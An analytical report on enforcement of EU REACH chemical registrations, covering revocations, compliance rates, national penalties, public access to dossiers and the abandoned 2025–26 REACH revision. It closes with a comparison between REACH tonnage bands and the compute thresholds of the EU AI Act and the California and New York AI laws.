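Only the last of these depends on the contents of the dossier. According to AgroPages' *ECHA to review completeness of registrations*, ECHA can reopen the completeness check on an existing registration, set a deadline for the missing information and revoke the registration if the company misses it. ECHA's Board of Appeal confirmed this power in a dispute about charcoal, which many companies had registered separately instead of jointly. ECHA then prepared to reopen about 700 individual registrations, 1.5% of the total.

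Most companies corrected their dossiers when ECHA used this power. EcoMundo's *4 registration dossiers revoked by ECHA* reports that ECHA contacted 118 individual registrants of charcoal, and 81 of them joined the existing joint submission. When ECHA rechecked the completeness of 39 registrations in 2016, companies updated 35, and ECHA revoked some of the others.

Companies therefore respond to a credible threat of losing a registration, at least when they can fix the problem quickly. But a completeness check does not cover data quality, so ECHA can use this power only when a required item is missing, not when a company has supplied a poor study or an unconvincing read-across argument.

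### The 206 cancellations of 2025

ECHA issued 206 decisions invalidating or revoking registrations in 2025, more than the 150 it had expected. They amount to about 0.2% of all registrations.

ECHA does not break down the 206, so it is unclear how many concerned defunct companies and how many formal defects. In the same part of its annual report, ECHA mentions companies that had stopped production, companies under sanctions and companies that no longer existed, and says it had improved its procedure for the last group.

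Under ECHA's reading of the law, none of the 206 companies can have lost its registration for ignoring an order to supply better data. Some may have lost it because a required item was missing altogether. Others may have given up their registrations to avoid paying for a study. The Estonian company may have done this, but its letter gives no motive. Demands for data can therefore reduce the number of suppliers on the market, but only if some choose to leave.

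### How many companies comply

ECHA assessed 241 replies in 2025. It judged about 70% sufficient and referred the other 30%, about 72 cases, to national authorities. ECHA counts 180 completed follow-ups to compliance checks that year, so the other 61 replies probably concerned testing proposals. Bergeson & Campbell give the same figures for 2024, including the 241 cases and the 70%, so one of the two years may be wrong.

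The rate was similar a decade earlier. In 2014 ECHA completed 282 follow-ups, and companies had complied in 72% of them, up from 64% in 2013, according to CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014*. ECHA issued 44 statements of non-compliance that year, 27 on testing proposals and 17 on compliance checks. In 30 cases, companies supplied the information after national authorities stepped in. That would be 68% of the year's 44 statements, but some of the 30 cases may have dated from earlier years.

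Companies comply more often when the correction is cheap. Changing a classification in a dossier takes much less time and money than running a 90-day animal study. ECHA contacted companies about 541 registrations that did not match the EU's official hazard classification for the substance. In 488 cases (90%), the company updated the registration or reported that it had stopped making or importing the substance, National Law Review reports. ECHA referred the other 53 to national authorities.

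None of these rates measures how long companies took to supply data. A company that supplies an adequate study two years late can be counted the same as one that met the deadline, depending on when ECHA examines the dossier.

### National penalties

Article 125 requires Member States to maintain a system of official controls. Article 126 requires their penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but each country decides what that means. ClientEarth's *Give bite to REACH* (2023) gives examples from a 2010 report by the consultancy Milieu.

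| Country | Penalties or approach under national law |
|---|---|
| Belgium | Fines of up to €55 million; withdrawal of a permit |
| Netherlands | Withdrawal of a permit |
| Portugal | Suspension of a business licence; withdrawal of a permit |
| Luxembourg and Czech Republic | Suspension of a business licence |
| Slovenia | Seizure of assets |
| France and Germany | Mainly administrative penalties |
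| Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Poland | Criminal law for most offences, especially serious ones |

In some countries the maximum fine was below €200,000. EEB listed prison terms of three months to eight years, and bans on selling the substance, in a 2019 presentation to national enforcement authorities. It also reported that Italy and Romania had no penalty for breaching Article 5. These comparisons are old, and some countries have probably changed their laws since.

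Countries also differed in how many people they assigned to the work. France had 26 inspectors for REACH, according to EEB, while Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had no dedicated unit.

These differences matter more now that ECHA sends its decisions to every company with a non-compliant dossier. Before 2019 it wrote mainly to the lead registrant, as Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA to prioritize REACH enforcement* explains. If six companies in six countries share an inadequate study, six authorities may now have to enforce the same decision, each with its own penalties. Katja vom Hofe, then chair of ECHA's enforcement network, said for this reason enforcement "needs to be harmonized to some extent".

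Much less is known about the penalties that authorities have imposed. According to ClientEarth, ECHA acknowledged in 2021 that the lack of yearly data made it hard to tell what enforcement was taking place. In a 2013 inspection project on registration duties, officials mostly gave written or verbal advice and seldom imposed fines or filed criminal complaints. In a project that ECHA's network reported on in 2023, written advice was also the most common response to breaches of the authorisation rules. ClientEarth's *Catch them cause you can* complains that authorities keep secret the names of companies that break those rules. Neither project dealt with companies that had ignored a demand for data, but both suggest that authorities prefer to persuade companies rather than punish them.

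### Whether delay pays

ClientEarth argues that controls and penalties are so weak that they encourage companies to break the rules. The strength of this incentive depends on what a study might reveal.

Companies gain the most from delaying a study when they have the most reason to fear the result. Suppose a study costs €120,000 and a company puts it off for three years. If the result would be harmless, the company gains only the return on its money, about €19,000 at 5% a year. But if the chemical earns €1 million a year and there is a 10% chance that the study would lead to an immediate ban, the delay is worth another €300,000 on average. If authorities fined only half of the companies that delayed, the fine would have to exceed €600,000 to remove that advantage, which is three times the maximum in some of the countries in the 2010 comparison.

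Industry can point to response rates showing that most companies supply the data once ECHA asks. Many also act without an order. The trade body Cefic estimated in *Stepping up enforcement of REACH* (2021) that companies in its voluntary programme would review 7,170 lead registrants' dossiers by 2026, covering a third of all registered substances. Cefic also warned that withdrawing a registration affects more than the company at fault. Customers may depend on the chemical, and other registrants may depend on a lead registrant that has failed to update the shared data. Cefic accepted withdrawal only as a last resort.

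The response rates are weaker evidence than they look. Companies should have had the data, or a valid reason for leaving them out, when they registered. A company counts as a success if it waits for ECHA's order and then obeys, even though it may have sold the chemical for years with an inadequate dossier. According to the Commission's review of REACH, as quoted by EEB, only 25% of dossier owners regularly reviewed their data, and half of all updates followed a request from ECHA. Since ECHA has checked less than a quarter of registrations, a company can reasonably expect to wait a long time for such a request.

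Cefic's warning about withdrawal is more persuasive, especially when companies share a faulty study. If one of six suppliers loses its registration, customers can usually buy from the other five. If all six rely on that study and lose their registrations together, the chemical disappears from the EU market, whether or not it is dangerous. The warning does not apply to larger fines, which would make delay less profitable without interrupting supply.

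## What the public can see of the data

ECHA has checked less than a quarter of registrations for compliance, but anyone can read part of a dossier free online. ECHA's *Dissemination and Confidentiality under the REACH Regulation* (2024), a manual for companies, says that ECHA publishes a dossier as soon as technically possible after it passes the completeness check. The public therefore usually sees the studies before ECHA checks their quality. A reader who knows some toxicology can look for gaps that ECHA hasn't found.

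### Three levels of access

Articles 118 and 119 of the regulation divide the information ECHA holds into three levels. The table's first two rows come from the European Parliament and Council text of Article 119, and the last row comes from Article 118 as reproduced in *Title XII Information* (2016).

| Level of access | Main items |
|---|---|
| Always public | Hazard classification and labelling; the result of each toxicity study; physical properties and behaviour in the environment; exposure levels below which the company expects no harm; guidance on safe use |
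| Public unless the company justifies secrecy | Study summaries; the total tonnage band; trade names; purity and hazardous impurities, if they affect the classification; other contents of the safety data sheet, such as the company's name |
| Normally secret | The full composition of a mixture; the precise use of a substance; the exact tonnage; links between a company and its customers |

A company can keep the summary of a study confidential but not the study's result. If a 90-day study found liver damage, for example, that finding stays public, along with the year of the study and the test guideline the laboratory followed. ECHA disregards any request to keep information in the top row confidential. In an emergency, it may disclose information from the bottom row to protect health or the environment.

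ECHA normally publishes a hazardous substance's systematic name, which describes its chemical structure. But a company can ask to hide the name for six years if the substance is new, or for longer if its only uses are in research or as an intermediate. The company then supplies a vaguer public name.

### How a company claims confidentiality

To keep an item from the middle row secret, the company marks it in the dossier and explains how publication could harm its own commercial interests or someone else's. It also pays a fee for most claims. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025) sets these standard rates:

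| Item | Company registering alone | Member of a joint submission |
|---|---|---|
| Study summary | €5,846 | €4,384 |
| Purity or impurities | €5,846 | €4,384 |
| Information in the safety data sheet | €3,897 | €2,923 |
| Tonnage band | €1,949 | €1,461 |
| Trade name | €1,949 | €1,461 |

Smaller companies pay less. A business in the smallest size class that registers alone and later asks to hide a study summary pays €245.

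ECHA publishes the item unless it accepts the company's reasons for keeping it confidential. While ECHA considers a claim to keep a chemical's name confidential, it withholds the name and any details that would reveal it, such as the molecular formula. A company whose claim fails can ask ECHA for an administrative review.

Each confidentiality claim covers one item in one dossier. If six companies have registered the same solvent and five of them hide its trade name, the sixth company's dossier can still reveal it. ECHA therefore advises companies in a joint submission to coordinate their claims. A company also has to repeat its claims whenever it updates its dossier, or ECHA may publish information it had kept confidential.

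ECHA issued 100 decisions on confidentiality requests in 2025, the number it had expected. That is few compared with the nearly 14,000 dossiers it received that year. The total does not separate accepted requests from rejected ones.

### One substance on ECHA CHEM

ECHA publishes the dossiers in ECHA CHEM, a database it launched in 2024, according to CIRS Group. A reader can search for a solvent by name or standard identification number. The substance's page links to a public dossier for each registrant. Most of the studies are in the lead registrant's dossier.

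A solvent's dossier has sections on its identity, classification, uses, physical properties, behaviour in the environment and toxicity. For long-term effects, the entries on repeated doses show whether the company tested the solvent itself, used data on a similar chemical, or omitted the study. If a field is empty, the page shows whether the company left it blank or ECHA removed the contents, and why, so readers can tell a missing study from a confidential one.

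In May 2025 ECHA added a new inventory of hazard classifications to the database, and in September it added information on regulatory action. A reader can now compare a company's own classification with the EU's official one, where there is one, and see whether the authorities are considering further controls.

Some weaknesses in a dossier are hard for outsiders to spot. The German agencies found that companies had often tested a material that did not match the registered substance. An outsider can check for this mistake only if the published dossier identifies the test material, and ECHA removes that information if the company has asked to hide the study summary or the chemical's name. In those cases ECHA generally also removes the company's reasons for using read-across, so readers can see that the company relied on another chemical's data but can't judge whether that was justified. However,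 ECHA always publishes the reasons if they are part of a public consultation on a proposed animal test.

Outsiders also can't see each company's tonnage band, which determines which studies the company must supply. ClientEarth's *10 years in* (2017) complained that ECHA refused to publish these bands, and the group repeated the complaint in its later campaign for REACH reform. ECHA publishes only a total for the substance. If that total is above 100 tonnes and there is no 90-day study, a reader can't tell whether a high-volume registrant has broken the law or every registrant's volume is too small to require one.

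The database is also better suited to looking up one substance than to studying thousands. ECHA offers study results as a downloadable dataset but did not update it in 2025 because of its move to the new system. It also postponed an update of the data it supplies to eChemPortal, an international search site. Each new version of a dossier replaces the previous one online, so outsiders can see what a company has changed only if they saved the old version.

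ECHA publishes less about a substance that a company notified under the pre-2008 rules for new chemicals, unless the company later moves into a higher tonnage band or proposes an animal test that requires public consultation.

### What a study summary leaves out

Neither list in Article 119 includes full study reports, which usually stay with the companies that paid for them. A full report of an animal study normally contains the results for each animal, while a summary condenses them into findings for each dose group.

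Suppose a summary of a 90-day rat study reports that the solvent caused no liver damage. The full report might record liver lesions in three of the ten males at the highest dose and in none of the ten untreated males. A difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the laboratory could reasonably have dismissed it. But a toxicologist with the full report could check whether the middle dose group also had lesions, how severe they were, and whether untreated rats in the laboratory's earlier studies had developed them. An outsider with only the summary would not know about the lesions.

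Outsiders also can't redo the statistics or find out whether the laboratory followed its plan. They can spot a study that was too short or used the wrong species, but they have to trust the company's account of what the laboratory observed, as ECHA's staff usually do in compliance checks.

### The dispute over 356 hazardous chemicals

In December 2010 the campaign group ChemSec asked ECHA for information on 356 chemicals. Most could cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, and the rest included chemicals that persist and build up in living things. ChemSec had not found enough information about them on ECHA's website. It wanted to know which companies made or imported them and the exact tonnages, or at least the total tonnage band for each chemical.

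ECHA refused to give the names or the exact tonnages. It argued that the names could expose links between suppliers and customers and that knowing who had registered a chemical was valuable to competitors. It said it had not yet calculated total tonnage bands. It later sent ChemSec a table of the bands in individual dossiers but did not guarantee the table's accuracy. ChemSec and ClientEarth took ECHA to court in May 2011.

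ECHA changed its practice before the judges ruled. It published total tonnage bands in June 2012 and began publishing company names that November, except where companies had obtained confidentiality. By April 2014 it had put online the names of 6,611 companies that had registered the chemicals on ChemSec's list.

The EU's General Court ruled on 23 September 2015 in case T-245/11, *ClientEarth v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2015), with a different result for each request:

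- **Company names:** The court annulled ECHA's refusal for the names that were still secret in April 2014. It did not rule on those already online.
- **Exact tonnages:** ECHA had been entitled to refuse. The law presumes that disclosure would harm commercial interests, and the campaigners had not identified a specific public interest strong enough to outweigh this.
- **Total tonnage bands:** ECHA did not have to supply figures it had not yet calculated.

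The campaigners had argued that tonnages were information about emissions into the environment, which EU law generally requires authorities to release even if disclosure harms a company. The General Court replied that selling a chemical is not the same as emitting it. An emission has to be real, not just possible, and some chemicals never reach the environment if companies use them as intended. The judges also noted that the campaigners hadn't explained why the total tonnage band would not be enough.

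Article 119 requires ECHA to publish total bands, but in the ruling on those bands, the judges held that nobody can use a request for documents to make ECHA create data it does not have. By the same reasoning, people can't obtain a full study report from ECHA if only the report's owner has it.

In this dispute, outsiders used the public record to expose missing information, though the gaps were in company names and volumes, not toxicity studies. It is uncertain how much the campaigners contributed to the change. The Commission's legal service had advised in December 2010, three weeks after ChemSec's request, that ECHA had to publish registrants' names. ECHA's director decided to do so on 3 May 2011, three days before the campaigners filed their case. The request and the threat of a lawsuit may have hastened the decision, but ECHA was already reviewing its practice. The judgment mattered more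 for exact tonnages, because it confirmed that ECHA could keep them secret.

### The common data platform

In November 2025 the EU adopted a group of laws called "One Substance, One Assessment". One of them creates a common data platform, run by ECHA, for information that companies and authorities now submit under many EU laws. The text that the European Parliament approved that October, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), requires the Commission and five EU agencies, including those for food safety, medicines and the environment, to contribute their data.

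The platform could make it easier to test companies' claims against independent evidence. For example, a company might omit a study of build-up in fish because its chemical is unlikely to reach water, while environmental measurements that Member States send to the EU show the chemical in rivers. If the platform holds both the dossier and the measurements, an official can see the contradiction without searching several databases.

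The law sets the widest possible access as a general principle, but only authorities will see all the data on the platform, including confidential business information. Some records are left out altogether, such as the exact recipes of hazardous mixtures and most documents from authorities' internal work. Data on medicines will arrive in stages, starting with selected active ingredients, and the medicines agency has up to six years to begin adding older data on them.

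### Trade secrets and copying abroad

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. For example, a full recipe would help a rival copy a product. In the ChemSec case, ECHA argued that exact tonnages would reveal market shares and could raise problems under competition law. Even the total tonnage band can be sensitive if a substance has only one registrant, because it reveals that company's own band. Cefic, which supported ECHA in court, welcomed the judgment as balanced, according to the European Rubber Journal's *EU chemicals body secures protection for sensitive REACH data* (2015).

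The case for hiding company names is weaker. Only 95 registrants of the chemicals on ChemSec's list had asked ECHA to keep their identity secret, compared with the 6,611 companies whose names were online. The fee or the paperwork may have deterred some companies, but few seem to have considered their names an important secret.

Publishing study summaries also creates a risk for the studies' owners. Within the EU, a company that registers a chemical later has to help pay for an existing study during the study's first 12 years in a REACH dossier. But a competitor could copy the published summary of a €120,000 study and use it to register the chemical in another country without paying. The study's owner would then have to enforce its rights in that country.

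A company registering alone can try to prevent copying by asking ECHA to withhold the summary. The fee of €5,846 is about 5% of the cost of this study, so it should not deter a company that expects to lose much more from copying. But the company has to convince ECHA, and the study's result stays public even if ECHA agrees.

A competitor that copies a summary saves the full cost if the foreign regulator accepts summaries without asking who owns the study, but gains little if the regulator requires the complete report or proof of permission. Keeping full reports private therefore protects companies' investment, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the studies properly.

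TRIPS, an international trade agreement quoted by the General Court, offers a way to reconcile publishing data with protecting companies' commercial interests. It covers test data that governments require before approving medicines and farm chemicals containing new ingredients, so it does not directly apply to most industrial chemicals. Governments may disclose such data if they take steps to prevent unfair commercial use. The EU could publish full study reports while barring other companies from using them without permission in their own registrations. It already restricts the use of study summaries in this way, but it can't make regulators in other countries do the same.

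## Proposals to make registrations expire or be revoked

A REACH registration has no end date. A company that registered a solvent in 2010 can still sell it under that registration today, and the dossier stays current only if the company keeps updating it. In 2025 the European Commission planned to limit registrations to ten years and to let ECHA cancel the registrations of companies that persistently failed to supply data. It dropped both ideas, along with the rest of the REACH reform, in April 2026.

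### The duty to update

Article 22 of REACH requires registrants to update their registrations "without undue delay" when relevant information changes. These changes include a new company name or address, a change in the substance's composition, a move to another tonnage band, a new use, and new knowledge of the risks. In 2020 the Commission set deadlines in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435. Companies have three months for most updates and six, nine or 12 months for more complex ones.

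A company can't meet these deadlines unless it notices the change. In 2019 inspectors in 28 countries asked 813 companies whether they had a system for noticing such changes. According to ECHA's 2021 summary of the results, quoted by Food Packaging Forum, 55% had no system and 18% had breached the duty to update.

The original figures in ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) are slightly different. 408 companies (50%) had no system for tracking volumes, and 463 (57%) had none for tracking uses. The 18% refers to substances, not companies. Inspectors found 166 substances whose registrations needed an update, and companies had not updated 30 of them. Another 11 updates were incomplete, and counting those would raise the share to 25%.

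The sample was not representative, because each country chose which companies to inspect. It also included 135 companies that only used chemicals others had registered, and so had no registration of their own to update. If none of the 135 had a tracking system, then about 40% of the remaining companies had no system for tracking volumes and about 48% had none for tracking uses.

Some of the systems were also too slow. Of the companies that tracked their volumes, 20% reviewed them only once a year, so they could easily miss a three-month deadline.

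New research is harder to track than sales. In a study by the consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler (2017), 68% of respondents had no system for checking whether new data were available. Lead registrants were more active than other companies. They had updated more than half of their dossiers by early 2019, according to the presentation *Dossier update experiences* (2019), but most updates followed a request or letter from ECHA.

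### What the Commission proposed

On 3 April 2025, the Commission presented its plans to CARACAL, its expert group of national chemicals authorities. The Commission never published a draft law, so many of the details are known only from summaries.

*European Commission update on REACH with a focus on Space*, a June 2025 slide deck by three officials (Fabre, Beekman and Vitobello, 2025), listed a power for ECHA to revoke registration numbers for repeated non-compliance. In a letter to the Dutch parliament that November, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was considering revocation for "persistent incompliance or an expiry of the technical dossier".

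The ten-year period comes from accounts of the April presentation, including ClientEarth's *Directions for the REACH revision* (2025). The four grounds for revocation in the table come from H2Compliance's *EU REACH Revision*, a consultancy's summary written with the help of AI.

| Proposed ground for revocation | Can ECHA already revoke on this ground? |
|---|---|
| The ten-year validity period has ended | No |
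| The dossier fails a new completeness check, which ECHA could run at any time | Yes, though the reform would have made the power explicit |
| The company misses a deadline to replace an old, simplified registration with a full one | No |
| The company does not update its dossier after an evaluation decision, such as an order to supply a study | No, according to ECHA |

ECHA would have decided each case. A company that lost its registration would have had to stop making, importing and selling the substance in quantities of one tonne a year or more.

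The proposals had apparently not settled what hearing a company would get before its registration was revoked. In a companion article, H2Compliance said only that the process would need to be transparent and "offer procedural guarantees". Since the Esso ruling, ECHA has needed a formal decision even to declare a reply inadequate, so it would almost certainly have needed one to revoke a registration.

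### How much renewal would have achieved

The Commission presented renewal as a minimal burden, according to ClientEarth, and any ordinary update would have restarted the ten-year clock. For example, a company that registered a solvent in 2018 and reported a new address in 2027 would have extended its registration to 2037, even if it never looked at its studies again.

Expiry would therefore mainly have removed registrations that companies had abandoned, which ClientEarth calls "zombie dossiers". This would have made ECHA's database more accurate but would not have ensured that the remaining dossiers contained good data.

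ClientEarth cites an ECHA figure that companies update only 10% of registrations each year. If every registration had the same independent 10% chance of an update each year, 35% would go ten years without one and need renewal. The real share would probably be higher, because some companies update often and others never do.

Revoking registrations when companies ignore an order would have had more effect on data quality. With that power, ECHA could have stopped sales itself in the worst of the roughly 72 cases it referred to national authorities in 2025.

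However, the earlier steps would have taken as long as they did in the Polynt case. The Commission also did not define "repeated" or "persistent" in either document. If a company had to ignore several orders before losing its registration, it could have kept selling for years longer.

### The dispute over the ten-year limit

The German chemical industry association VCI put the ten-year limit first among its objections. VCI's *REACH Revision* (2025) warned that companies might have to pay higher fees and meet higher data requirements at each renewal, and called the plan a "fee generating bureaucratic perpetuum mobile". Cefic said it was "absurd" to call the Commission's proposals simplification.

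Environmental groups thought ten years was too long. EEB (2025) wanted registrations to last three to five years, with ECHA renewing only those that complied with the law. It also understood from the Commission that the time limit would impose no extra costs on companies. ClientEarth suggested about five years, with a public clock showing customers and investors when a company had last updated its dossier.

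VCI's complaint about bureaucracy would be weak if renewal meant little more than confirming that a registration was still in use. It would be much stronger against EEB's version, which would require someone to check the data before each renewal. With about 68,500 registrations, a ten-year cycle would mean roughly 6,850 checks a year, nearly six times the number of registrations that ECHA's compliance checks covered in 2025. A five-year cycle would mean twice as many checks a year. Without many more staff, ECHA would have to renew registrations without a proper check or leave companies waiting.

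National authorities seem to have liked the idea of a time limit. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH revision plans under criticism* (2025) lists Chemical Watch headlines reporting that they welcomed the ten-year plan and that EU countries found the revision process "vague".

Revocation was less controversial. According to EEB, industry representatives had supported it in the past, and Cefic had accepted it as a last resort in 2021. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory studied minutes of lobby meetings held in 2025 and identified the five issues that industry contested most. Food Packaging Forum's *Analysis shows ongoing lobbying efforts from chemicals industry against REACH revision* (2026) lists the five, which include registering polymers and allowing for the combined effects of several chemicals, but not expiry or revocation. The end of the reform is therefore not good evidence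 that governments or industry had rejected revocation itself.

### From promise to withdrawal

The Commission promised the revision in October 2020, in its Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, and held a public consultation from January to April 2022, according to the European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard*. EEB and CHEM Trust's *Waiting for REACH* (2023) quotes a Belgian minister as saying that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had since approved the one for REACH. The minister called this the last hurdle, but no proposal followed.

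The Commission also released only heavily redacted versions of the assessment and the Board's opinion. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called the Commission's handling of the request for these documents "maladministration".

In October 2024 most environment ministers called for an urgent review of REACH, according to Agence Europe's *Revising REACH, banning PFAS*. The Commission planned to update its impact assessment by August 2025 and publish a proposal late that year. ClientEarth said in April that many of the options were too unclear to judge and that the Commission should take the time it needed to collect evidence.

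On 26 September 2025 the Board gave the new version a negative opinion. Its reasons are known only second-hand. *REACH revision* (2025), a notice from the fragrance industry association IFRA, cites unnamed sources as saying that the Board found the proposal inadequately justified and its effects on the industry's competitiveness inadequately assessed.

ChemRadar's *EU REACH 2.0 Faces Further Delay Due to Negative Opinion* (2026) gives a different account, listing poor hazard data, slow procedures and uneven enforcement as the Board's concerns. These closely match the problems in REACH that the Commission wanted to fix, so ChemRadar may have confused the reasons for the reform with the Board's objections to it. IFRA's account fits the Board's role better. If it is right, the Board faulted the Commission's case for the reform, which does not mean it found that expiry or revocation would not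 work.

Agence Europe reported in *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation* that Commissioner Jessika Roswall told ministers on 21 October there was no timeline for the revision. EU heads of government called for a revision the same month, and the Council did so again in December. By March 2026, however, the Commission was preparing to abandon the revision and change REACH without a new law, according to Weizman (2026) in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*.

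Commissioner Roswall confirmed the decision on 27 April, arguing that companies needed legal certainty and that this was the wrong time to reopen REACH. National Law Review also pointed to growing pressure from political parties and Member States, notably Germany. Cefic and VCI supported the decision, while environmental groups opposed it, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

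Environment ministers discussed the decision on 25 June 2026. The presidency of the Council of the European Union had cited rising energy costs and foreign competition in its briefing, and warned that a full revision would bring prolonged uncertainty. Ministers agreed not to reopen REACH "for the time being", according to Agence Europe's *European Ministers agree not to reopen REACH*. Roswall told them, "we can improve effectiveness within the current framework". The minutes published by the Council of the EU (2026) record only an exchange of views, so the agreement was a political signal and not a binding decision.

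### What the Commission can still change

The presidency's briefing suggested using comitology, which can amend the technical annexes, to update data requirements for newly recognised types of hazard and to standardise and digitalise safety data sheets. The Commission had already considered requiring more data on endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones.

The Commission can't make registrations expire, or let ECHA revoke them when companies ignore an order, by amending an annex. These changes would alter the registration system in the main articles, so they need a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the Council. Requiring companies to register polymers would also need a new law.

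Updating is a partial exception. The Commission set the current deadlines for updates in an implementing regulation, so it could presumably shorten them in the same way. It is less clear whether it could require companies to review their dossiers at fixed intervals. ClientEarth wanted the revised law to let the Commission require regular updates, for example every two years, which suggests the Commission may lack this power now. Even if the Commission does have it, a company that missed a review would keep its registration unless ECHA had one of the existing grounds to cancel it.

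Industry and campaigners also disagree about changes that need no new law. Cefic wants to make ECHA's screening strategy the central process for deciding how to control a chemical's risks. *Debunking CEFICs simplification agenda* (2026), by the environmental federation EEB, argues that Cefic's proposals would weaken REACH.

A separate law on ECHA itself is still going ahead. The Commission proposed the ECHA Basic Regulation in July 2025 to move the rules on how the agency is run from REACH into their own law. Member States' representatives endorsed a compromise text on 22 July 2026, and the presidency of the Council of the European Union sent it to the Parliament's environment committee.

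The Commission has promised stricter action against illegal imports and better market surveillance. According to National Law Review, its July 2025 action plan for the chemical industry included linking REACH to the EU's Single Window for customs, which would help officers check registrations at the border. This could catch importers that have never registered, but a company that has ignored an order for a 90-day study still has a valid registration number and would pass the check.

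## Tonnage bands and compute thresholds for AI models

Legislators who want evidence on the dangers of AI models have to decide which developers must test their models, without yet knowing which models are dangerous. Chemicals law has the same problem, and REACH goes by yearly tonnage to decide which companies must test. The main AI laws go by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers have legal duties when a model's compute is above a set amount, called a compute threshold.

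### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU and California have thresholds in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties above it | Test the model; assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents; secure the model against theft | Publish basic facts about the model; report safety incidents | Similar to California's |
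| Extra duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; assess catastrophic risks | Similar to California's |

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of all general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

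*California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. A company that trains even one model that exceeds this threshold becomes a "frontier developer", but it has to publish reports only on the models that exceed it.

Lawmakers narrowed the California bill in response to opposition. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation.

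New York's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version uses California's definition of a covered model. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the state also adopted California's revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

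### How to calculate compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

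Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of California's.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

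The formula covers the initial training on text. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Both the EU and California count this later training towards the total. The EU also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, which California's definition does not mention.

### Falling below the threshold

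Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the example model a year later would take about a sixth of the compute.

| Year of training | Operations needed for the same capability | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
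| One year later | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Two years later | 1 × 10²⁴ | No |

After about nine months, a developer could match the model while staying below the EU threshold. For a model trained at California's threshold of 10²⁶, this would take about 15 months. These estimates are rough, because sixfold is an average across general tests of ability, and the compute needed for dangerous skills may fall at a different rate. A developer without the best methods will also need more compute than the leading companies.

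Some of the most capable models are already below California's threshold. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 therefore doesn't require Anthropic to publish reports on those models.

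The largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models, as a commenter noted in an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If even one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law. But Kaplan thinks a company might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one training run, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Such a company would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models were.

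Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a lot of it for experiments. A company's total research compute might therefore be a more durable test than the compute used for a single model, but it would reveal less about any particular model.

### What each measure leaves out

Tonnage and compute are both easy to measure, but tonnage is a rough guide to people's exposure to a chemical rather than its toxicity, while compute is a rough guide to a model's capability. Capability is closer to hazard, because a model can't help someone build a weapon unless it has the relevant skills. The nearest AI counterpart of tonnage is the number of people who use a model.

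| Measure | Stands for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes a year | Exposure | How toxic the chemical is |
| Training compute | Capability | How many people use the model, and how well its safeguards work |
| Number of users | Exposure | What the model can do |

Exposure matters for AI because more users means more chances of misuse. Suppose one user in ten million would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. A model with 100 million users would have about ten such people, while a model with 10,000 users would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having any. If the model contains no useful information about weapons, the number of users doesn't affect this risk.

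But a count of users can badly understate the danger of a capable model. A stolen model, unlike a stolen drum of solvent, can be copied without limit. A model that a company uses only internally has no outside users, but it could still cause harm, for example by breaking into other organisations' computers. For the most severe risks, compute is therefore a better starting point than the number of users.

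The EU could leave the REACH tonnage bands unchanged for years because a tonne of solvent is the same amount in 2026 as in 2008. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, corresponds to a different level of AI capability each year.

Tonnage is also easier to verify, because inspectors can use invoices and customs records. Few people outside an AI company can see how much compute it used, and Jiqizhixin (机器之心) reports that outsiders have often overestimated the compute used for Anthropic's models. A regulator would need records from the company or its computing supplier.

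### A graduated scheme with both measures

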